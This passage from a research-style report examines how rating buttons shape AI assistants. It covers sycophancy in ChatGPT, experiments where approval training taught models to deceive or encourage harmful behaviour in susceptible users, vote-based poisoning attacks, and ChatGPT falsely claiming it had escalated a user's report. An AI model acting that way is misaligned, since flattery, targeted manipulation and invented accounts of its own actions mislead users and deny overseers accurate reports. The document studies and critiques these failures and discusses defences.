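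If OpenAI first used the thumbs reward in April, the reward can't explain the flattery in March, although it may have made the flattery worse. OpenAI's two accounts leave some doubt about the timing. In the first, the company says it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, while in the second, it says the April update "introduced" an additional reward based on them. OpenAI may have used the ratings in a different way before April. The evidence that training for user approval caused the sycophancy is therefore stronger than the evidence that the thumbs buttons in particular did.

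Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" to make their replies look better. By that description, the ChatGPT episode was reward hacking, like the case of the Meta chatbot that said goodbye needlessly because goodbyes earned hearts. OpenAI's case was harder to detect because people often enjoy praise, whereas a needless goodbye is obviously useless.

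### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. Separately, it promised to let users give feedback in real time and to use ratings in a way that would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

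In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but gave no details of either change. It also said it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, though it still paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Tracking return rates would not have stopped the April update, because users had returned to HH more often.

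GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model the same month. According to OpenAI's own figures, repeated in PCWPlus' October 2026 Hungarian news report *Egy korszak véget ér*, the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying subscribers. The improvement is large, but it came with an entirely new model, so it doesn't show how much the new approach to feedback contributed.

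### Commercial pressure

Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley's message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Two months later, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told employees in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call for more training on data that includes one-click feedback. Altman also set a goal of topping the LM Arena ranking, which GPT-4o had once done with record scores.

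The memo may be consistent with what OpenAI promised in the spring, since "better use" could mean cleaner data or stronger safeguards. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence, and a spokeswoman said the company balanced that feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI's accounts don't give the weight of any reward signal before or after the episode.

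The Journal also reports that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it. The report doesn't connect the employees' concerns with sycophancy, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise about blocking releases, but it does show that executives could still put a deadline ahead of staff objections.

Some critics object to the goal of keeping people coming back, not only to the weight of one signal. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots for this goal "presented risks". Krueger had tested an earlier model's replies to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts years before, and said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". People involved in GPT-4o's training told the Journal some staff had also warned that overusing user signals could make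 the model unsafe.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update can't explain all of these cases, because it was fully available for only a few days and one of the people who died had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. The cases also don't establish what caused each crisis, and OpenAI and others consider AI's role in such illnesses unsettled.

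### GPT-4o's retirement and the 2026 models

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, officially because use had declined, with only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still choosing it each day. Officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on reporting by the Journal. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement, and some users tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

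Their loyalty is a problem for the plan to focus on long-term satisfaction. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. A victims' group has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. Someone the model has helped and someone who has come to depend on it may both return every day for a year and give it high ratings. To tell them apart, OpenAI would need to know how users are doing outside the chat, which clicks and return visits don't show.

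OpenAI still officially aims to avoid sycophancy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the revised document's warning about a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The document asks models to consider how users might respond after learning more or thinking more carefully, while leaving the decision to users. This is close to the distinction between immediate and considered approval that the thumbs reward missed, but the document states OpenAI's aims and doesn't measure how its models behave.

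Results for current models are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests and deceptive behavior among its headings on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, but not sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it under another heading or in a separate evaluation. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the flattery as bad as ever. The reporter's own tests "told a different story", but there were only five, too few to settle the question.

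The same system card's section on hallucinations has a heading for performance in cases that users flagged. Using flagged conversations as test questions is less risky than rewarding approval directly, because OpenAI can check the new answers against the facts, whether or not the user would have liked them.

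## Can ratings be used to manipulate users, or the model?

In experiments, ratings have led to the manipulation of both users and models. Models trained on simulated users' approval learned to deceive those users or encourage harmful plans, and dishonest votes made small models prefer false claims. The evidence from live products is less direct. The closest case is the April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users, although flattery is milder than much of what the experiments produced.

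### How a model learns to seek approval

A model can learn to seek approval without ever receiving a rating as input. Training on ratings makes replies like the approved ones more likely in every conversation, including those with users who never rate a reply. "Seeking approval" here describes a pattern in the replies, whether or not the model wants approval.

Training can turn a slight preference among users into a strong habit. Suppose a model is equally likely to agree with a user's plan or to criticize it, and users prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.2. If training maximizes the reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the ideal result is

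new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β).

With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4, so the model now agrees 88% of the time. A weaker penalty would raise that percentage further.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this effect more generally. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the change depends on which of the original model's replies tend to get a higher learned reward. If they are the ones that endorse the user's view, training makes endorsement more common.

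### An experiment with susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on user ratings can lead a model to manipulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers used KTO to train the model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

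| Task | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing a personal problem, such as drug use | Support for what the user wanted to do | To encourage the harmful behavior |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advising on a first try at something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
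| Answering political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion weights, developed similar problems.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behavior. This is plausible for the booking task, since no user could see that the tool had failed. It is much less plausible for conversations about personal problems, because many people would prefer honest advice about, for example, their drug use. The researchers therefore repeated the conversations about personal problems with a mix of users, as few as 2% of whom rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice.

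A simple calculation shows why training favors this. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of honest advice and 2 approve only of encouragement.

| Strategy | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2 |
| Encouragement only for the 2 who reward it | 100 |

The third strategy gets the highest rating if the model can tell the two groups apart. A company watching the average would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and might take this for a small improvement.

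The model could tell them apart because its context described each user. The descriptions of susceptible users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. This made the task easier, but the researchers report that the result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A real assistant may get similar clues from the conversation or from stored memory.

Paid raters are harder to target this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its reply. It can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

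The experiment's main weakness is that its ratings were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some were unrealistic, especially in the task about trying something harmful. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would rate this way. That seems likely for some kinds of flattery, but the experiment can't show how many real users would reward encouragement to take drugs.

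### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety training to each round. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, the model remained almost as harmful in conversations about personal problems. But the model did better on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the safety training had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the bad behavior, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognize as harmful.

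In conversations about personal problems, GPT-4o-mini recognized most of the harmful replies, but some bad behavior remained there too. The filter let borderline conversations through, and the model learned from them to write clearly harmful replies.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. These tests contain general questions, without the clues about the user that triggered the harmful replies. A developer would be more likely to find the problem by reading conversations from the training data, which outsiders normally can't do.

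The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes included a plan to deceive the user for their own benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, so this may not be evidence of intent.

### Are larger models safer?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four tasks and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmful each model became towards these users than towards the others.

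The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger models exploited susceptible users less when acting as a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving advice as a general assistant (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72).

The life coach received an explicit description of the user's weaknesses, whereas the general assistant had to infer them from the user's writing style. To test whether this mattered, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general assistant into a therapist, added explicit descriptions and removed the differences in writing style. The results were then close to the life coach's. Larger models apparently respond better to a clear warning that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at detecting that a user wants validation and supplying it.

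Two models with about 7 billion weights that hadn't been through safety training exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size alone didn't protect users. Most of the seven safety tests the researchers examined didn't predict which models would turn harmful. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted harm well for general advice but not for the life coach.

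The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five replies to the same message and trained it on the differences in their ratings. Williams and colleagues instead picked the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations in each round. Picking from the extremes gives a rare harmful reply with a very high rating a better chance of entering the training data.

These were small models, several of them from 2023 and 2024, and the ratings again came from a language model. The results may not carry over to the much larger models in today's assistants.

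El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar problem when models competed for a simulated audience. Training that increased sales by 6.3% came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. These are relative increases, so they don't show how common deception was. Winning customers or votes also differs from earning a thumbs-up, but in each case the training rewarded what the audience liked.

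### Real people and a misleading shopping assistant

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested their trained chatbots as shopping advisers for real people. Only the chatbots could see the full list of each product's features, so customers had to ask about them.

The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated customers. The customers rated one version immediately after the chat, and the other only after finding out whether the product met their needs. Then 200 people each used one of the two versions in a simulated store, where they had to find a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution.

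| Result for real participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price. People who used the first version therefore did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

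With about 100 people per version, the difference in immediate satisfaction has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the 0.05-point gap could easily be due to chance. A thumbs-up button would have given the company almost no sign that one version was misleading its customers.

The remedy works because the chatbot's claims can't change the outcome. If the television doesn't have 8K resolution, promising that it does may raise an immediate rating but will lower a later one. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes, so no one had to wait for a delivery. Mistakes in the simulation don't have to give the chatbot a reason to lie, as long as its claims don't influence the simulation.

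This is easier for advice about a television than for advice about a divorce, where the outcome may take years and depends on much besides the conversation. The participants also chose from a few fixed questions and read replies written in advance. Still, the study provides evidence from real people that training on immediate approval can produce a chatbot that people like at first and later regret trusting.

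### What ratings of real Claude conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of harm in real use. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Claude models to classify the conversations:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
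2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale, from "none" to "severe", for three risks: that the conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions.
3. If a risk was moderate or severe, Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as the user expressing regret.

In severe cases of the first kind, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy or were divine. In the second, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In the third, it wrote complete messages to partners or family members, which users apparently sent unchanged.

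Severe cases were rare. The risk of false beliefs was the most common, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The rates for the other two were each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Moderate or severe risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

These rates are rough estimates. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would meet it whenever the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate".

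The researchers then used the same method on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across topics.

Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment, often by expressing regret. But ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, probably because they hadn't noticed the mistake.

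This correlation doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude to manipulate anyone. Users often asked for validation or a ready-made message, and may have given a thumbs-up because Claude did what they asked. The study has no data on how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

The researchers did test one possible link to training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to bring out harmful replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times. They then scored the replies with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. Harmful replies stayed about as common when the top-scoring reply was chosen from a larger number, so this reward model didn't strongly encourage the problem, but it didn't correct it either.

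A company could test whether ratings cause such behavior by repeating Meta's comparison of different weights for user approval and counting how often each version of the model confirms delusions or makes decisions for users.

### Loops inside a conversation

Approval can also do harm without any training, if it enters the context. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examines a setup in which one language model writes a text, another judges it, and the first revises it. Over several rounds, with no change to the weights, the judge's scores can rise while the quality, as people would judge it, stays the same or falls. The problem was less severe with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and worse when the writer and the judge shared the same conversation history.

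In experiments by Song and colleagues, scores in the context helped GPT-4.1 solve number puzzles, where a program could check the final answer. A writing task has no such check, so a model may learn to satisfy the judge without improving the text. A product that added users' ratings to the context could have the same problem within a single chat.

Typed approval already enters the context. *Who's in Charge?* examines conversations with a risk of false beliefs. Users in these conversations often asked for confirmation, received it and then made a bigger claim. Most of these patterns escalated over the conversation. Each confirmation stayed in the context, where it could make the next one more likely, even if nobody clicked a button or trained on the chat.

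### Can a few users change the model for everyone?

Anyone who rates replies can influence a model trained on the ratings. Unlike accidental clicks, coordinated votes all push the same way.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who had only a normal user's access and could write messages and vote on the replies, but couldn't write the replies or edit the training data. The researchers created feedback imitating such an attack, mixed it with ordinary feedback, and trained small open models on the result. The main results come from Zephyr-7B.

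The attack worked well on multiple-choice questions. When 200 of 2,000 training examples were hostile, the share of answers accepting a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's general knowledge score hardly changed, so a routine test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

On open-ended questions, however, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the news, even with the same amount of hostile feedback. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. So a user who simply asked about the subject would usually not have received the false claim.

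The attack worked better with code. After training on 200 hostile examples, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

Adding ordinary feedback didn't weaken the attack much. With 100 hostile examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice answers. The ordinary examples were about other subjects, so they did little to counter the false claim. Honest votes on the same subject would probably have worked better, which suggests that rarely discussed subjects are more vulnerable to the attack than popular ones.

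The result also depended on the training method. With DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the effect was much smaller, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

Other studies differ on how much hostile data an attack needs. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which manipulating 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a hidden harmful behavior. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that an attacker who can only add data may need a large amount of it. Both findings could be right, since changing one narrow behavior probably takes less data than changing how a model behaves in general.

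### Detecting hostile raters

A single suspicious rating is hard to interpret, because an honest user may have made a mistake or noticed something others missed. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether it helps to look at everything a user has submitted.

They used a simpler task than rating replies, in which simulated users labeled messages as safe or unsafe. Half the users were honest, and the other half, the "trolls", usually gave the wrong label. The most successful method had these steps:

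1. Split the data into several parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and have it predict the labels.
3. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions.
4. Discard all data from users who disagree too often.
5. Discard any other labels that disagree with the predictions.

The table shows the error rate of the final classifier on correctly labeled messages.

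| Training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Honest users only | 4% |
| Half trolls, no filter | 31% |
| Half trolls, suspicious labels removed one by one | 19% |
| Half trolls, users' records also considered | 12% |
| Half trolls, all wrong labels removed perfectly | 8% |

Several labels from the same user distinguish trolls from honest users more reliably than one label does. Suppose honest users disagree with the classifier on 10% of labels and trolls on 80%. If each user has given 10 labels and the filter rejects anyone with at least five disagreements, it will catch about 99% of trolls and reject only about 0.2% of honest users. With one label per user, rejecting every disagreement would miss 20% of trolls and discard 10% of honest labels.

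Many users of AI assistants rarely rate anything, so their records are too short for this method to work well. An attacker could also have several accounts, each with only a few ratings.

Filters can increase errors even when there is no attack. With only honest users, the best method raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it threw away some correct labels. A correction may look suspicious because the model is wrong. If a classifier has learned that February 1900 had 29 days, it could discard the thumbs-down from the one user who knew it had 28.

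One type of troll submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognize and labeled them all safe. No method lowered the error rate in this case. It was 21% without a filter, and some methods made it much worse, up to 38%. The data contained no correct labels for messages of this kind, so the classifier could not check the false ones against correct ones.

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. Once again, considering a user's other messages made bad messages easier to detect. However, they didn't test whether the approach could detect dishonest ratings.

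### Other defenses

A company can limit how much one account contributes to training, but it then learns less from honest users who give a lot of feedback. Expert checks are slow, and automatic filters may not be enough. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which existing defenses gave only limited protection against reversed preference labels.

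Another approach is to remove raters' incentive to be dishonest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever other raters report.

Suppose three people want replies of 100, 200 and 600 words. If the company uses the average, replies will have 300 words, and the third person can raise this to 400 by claiming to want 900. If the company uses the middle value, replies will have 200 words whether that person asks for 600 or 900, so exaggerating is pointless. But the middle value ignores how strongly people feel. Using it is also a defense aimed at people who want a model that suits them, so it may not stop someone who only wants to cause damage.

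Filtering out unusual raters might also protect susceptible users. If a company discarded the votes of the 2% who rewarded harmful encouragement, training would reward the model less for targeting them. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues tested this, and the company would also lose legitimate feedback from people who may need help most.

### Attacks on live assistants

Some people behave badly towards live chatbots. Crowdworkers judged about 13% of a sample of messages from BlenderBot 3's users to be rude or inappropriate. Ju and colleagues also point to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users deliberately tried to teach bad behavior in 2016. Those users did so by sending Tay messages, not by rating its replies.

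Hillel and colleagues trained their own copies of open models rather than attacking a live assistant. They told major AI companies about the weakness, and they note that commercial products may have safeguards they couldn't examine. Their experiment doesn't show whether anyone has changed a live assistant through votes.

Outsiders would find such an attack hard to identify. An assistant could repeat a false claim because of hostile ratings, a web page in its training data, a bad search result or an ordinary mistake. The company could check whether a few accounts had repeatedly approved the claim, then retrain the model without their ratings to see whether the claim disappeared.

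## What do users believe the buttons do, and how does that affect trust?

Researchers have asked users why they rate replies and how easy they find it, but rarely what they think happens next. In the interviews that exist, users' beliefs range widely, from expecting their feedback to improve the assistant to doubting that anyone reads it. Most of the experiments on feedback, control and trust used systems other than AI assistants, such as social media feeds and image recognition, and later experiments found weaker effects than earlier ones.

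### What users expect

In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, 152 people had written comments through ChatGPT's feedback form. Their most common motive was to contribute to AI development, so many probably expected a later benefit rather than a better next reply. 29% agreed that their reasons for giving feedback had been addressed, 24% disagreed and 47% did neither. The high share of neutral answers is understandable because most respondents had no way of finding out. Only 17 of the 152 had received a follow-up or update from OpenAI, and 15 of those were satisfied with it.

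About 79% of all respondents thought they would probably give feedback again. Of the 78 people who hadn't used any of the options, only one said it was because they were dissatisfied but didn't believe feedback would lead to improvements. However, the survey was aimed at people who had already given feedback, so it probably missed many doubters.

Sharma and colleagues found in interviews that four of the five participants with little experience of using assistants for complex tasks hadn't known they could give feedback. One of the five said ChatGPT "never asked me to". The researchers counted typed corrections as feedback, so these users may have been missing the kind that affects the next reply. Experienced users corrected the assistant, but they often just repeated the request, started a new chat or switched to another model.

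In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with the online marketplace eBay, thirteen eBay buyers and sellers tried a mock-up of a feedback tool for the site's AI features. Some saw at once how feedback could help train models and fix problems. Others thought their feedback was valuable but doubted that the product team would read or act on it. Many expected a thumbs-down to send the AI's output and the exchange before it. Only two mentioned data they hadn't entered themselves, such as their location or purchase history.

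The seriousness of the problem also affected how participants tried to give feedback. When the researchers described a potentially harmful reply, some participants skipped the thumbs buttons, especially if they saw them as a simple vote, and looked for a reporting option or customer support instead. Some expected to be able to report the problem to the chatbot itself.

Forum posts illustrate the range of beliefs, though not how common each one is. In *How does the Feedback really work?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user guessed that a second AI agent criticized and corrected every response. Another warned, without giving evidence, that a "dislike" lowers the rating of the user's account and puts it at risk. A third called the warning preposterous and explained that the votes could go towards training. In *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?*, someone dismissed the buttons as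 a "feel good" feature for customers.

| Belief | How well it fits what companies have documented |
|---|---|
| A click corrects the assistant at once | Poorly. The rating normally stays out of the context. |
| A click trains the user's own copy of the model | Poorly. Users share a model, although some products store personal notes or settings. |
| A person reads the feedback | Partly. Google describes human reviewers, but doesn't promise that they read every report. |
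| A click can influence later training | Well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allow for this. |
| A click does nothing | Poorly. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT on thumbs ratings. |

Users can't easily correct a mistaken belief about the buttons by looking at the product. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. Most of the products they examined did not indicate what would happen to the feedback, including whether it would change the model for everyone or only that user's recommendations.

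### An assistant that claimed to have filed a report

In May 2025, Allan Brooks came out of a delusion that ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. ChatGPT had told him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission.

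According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), Brooks wanted OpenAI to fix the problem for other users and told ChatGPT that the conversation needed to be reported. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks questioned this, it insisted that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for the report's status a few hours later, ChatGPT said the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

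ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but ChatGPT couldn't have seen any flag that existed in May.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and described severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he objected and asked the team to escalate his report, they sent a general message about false answers, which encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". A third attempt was also unsuccessful. A thumbs-down was a poor substitute for escalation because it marks one reply as bad and doesn't ask anyone to contact the user or investigate.

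When a button gives no response, users don't know whether anyone received their report, so they have a reason to try another route. ChatGPT's false confirmation removed that reason. Brooks was skeptical enough to keep asking and eventually contacted OpenAI himself, but a more trusting person might have stopped after the first answer. OpenAI would then have had no report to act on, while the user believed staff were dealing with it.

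The false answers also came when accuracy mattered most. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. In the eBay interviews, some participants who weren't in crisis also wanted to report serious faults through the chatbot, which suggests that they too expected it to pass messages to the company.

Users who discover that an assistant has invented a report have reason to doubt what it says about its other functions, even when it is right. A filled-in thumb is less risky because it shows only that the product has received a click, which ordinary software can check before changing the icon.

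Adler recommends giving the assistant an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. Anthropic does some of this by telling Claude that it can mention the thumbs-down button to unhappy users. A company could also give the assistant a real reporting tool. The assistant would offer to send a report, send it if the user approved, and confirm it only after the tool had returned a reference number. The company would need enough staff to read the reports, or the confirmation would be accurate but of little use.

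### Do people like controls that don't work?

A button with no visible effect might still make people feel more in control. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, tested this with social media feeds in an interview study and an online experiment. People were more satisfied with a feed when it came with a control setting, whether or not the setting worked. A slider that was supposed to select posts by popularity but actually shuffled them raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. When the feed didn't match their expectations, people often blamed themselves.

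A larger experiment, with Vaccaro as one of the researchers, found much less. For Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, 762 Americans browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions:

- posts in order of time, with no setting;
- posts in random order, with no setting;
- a slider that selected posts by popularity;
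- an identical slider that selected random posts;
- a button that only swapped the first two threads.

The largest difference in satisfaction between any two versions was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, small enough to be due to chance. Follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found little difference.

The average effect was small partly because only 28% of people with the fake slider used it. Those who did were slightly more likely to feel in control, with the estimated probability rising from 8% to 12%, which seemed to make them a little more satisfied. People who left the slider alone were no more satisfied than people without one, and the swap button had no measurable effect. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the effect came from expecting the slider to improve the feed, not from clicking or from having a control on the screen.

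They also suggest why the original effect was so large. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving even the fake slider let people see more. In that case, the slider did benefit users, but not in the way its label described.

Research outside social media also gives reason for caution. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, an article in *Psychological Science*, reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

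Unlike a thumbs-down, which leaves the conversation the same, the fake slider visibly changed the feed as soon as someone moved it, so people could look for signs that it had worked. Hsu and colleagues didn't test controls with a delayed or invisible effect, such as a "see less like this" button, which would be more like a thumbs-down. Their results therefore give companies little reason to expect that merely having a rating button will make users happier.

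### Does giving feedback lower trust?

Asking for feedback may also draw attention to mistakes. In 2020, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan tested this with a simulated system that drew boxes around faces in photographs (*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*). One group marked each result as right or wrong. The other also corrected the boxes and was told the system would learn from the corrections. The second group trusted the system less, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The difference was statistically significant but accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

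The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they had been told, so either could have caused the result. The same researchers separated the two in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). They kept the data from two of the original conditions and added two new ones, for a total of 107 people in four groups:

| | Told that answers go to researchers for quality control | Told that the system learns from the answers |
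|---|---|---|
| Mark results as right or wrong | Original data | New data |
| Also correct the boxes | New data | Original data |

Everyone went through three rounds of 30 images, and the system was right on 80% of them in each round. The program paused for 45 seconds between rounds, supposedly to update, to make the claim about learning believable. On average, people in these groups slightly agreed that the system had used their feedback correctly.

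Telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect on their trust or their estimates of its accuracy. People who corrected the boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time, but their trust wasn't significantly lower, and the difference in their accuracy estimates narrowly missed statistical significance. The claim in the paper's abstract that giving feedback lowered trust is therefore stronger than this experiment's results support.

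The researchers' explanation is that people remember errors better after spending time correcting them. This is plausible, and it could apply to a user who has to explain in a comment box exactly what was wrong with a reply. A thumbs-down takes much less effort, so it should do less to make the error memorable.

Two further experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into computer science and history. Some participants could change which words the program treated as most relevant, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. This time, the type of feedback had no measurable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think people may mind correcting obvious errors more than adapting a system to their own way of thinking. These experiments can't confirm that explanation, because they also differed from the earlier work in other ways, such as using text instead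 of images.

People were also bad at noticing whether the system had changed. They thought it was getting worse in the face experiment and better in the text experiments, although its accuracy stayed constant throughout. A chat user who feels the assistant has improved after a few thumbs-downs could easily be wrong too.

Asking for feedback and then ignoring it may damage trust more than never asking. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision more if the leader had considered their input, but less if the leader had asked for it and then ignored it. Something similar seems possible with chat assistants. One of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed complained that an assistant apologized when corrected and then repeated the same answer. That user could see that the correction hadn't worked, but a user who clicks thumbs-down can't tell whether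 the company has ignored it, so any loss of trust may depend on what they expected.

None of these experiments tested the rating buttons of a chat assistant. They were also short. The face experiment took about 11 minutes on average, whereas people may use an assistant for years. To measure the effect directly, a company could randomly vary the explanation next to the buttons and, some weeks later, ask users what they think a click does and how much they trust the product. It would also need to check whether that trust was justified, because an explanation that made people trust a bad assistant more would not be an improvement.

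### What the forms leave out

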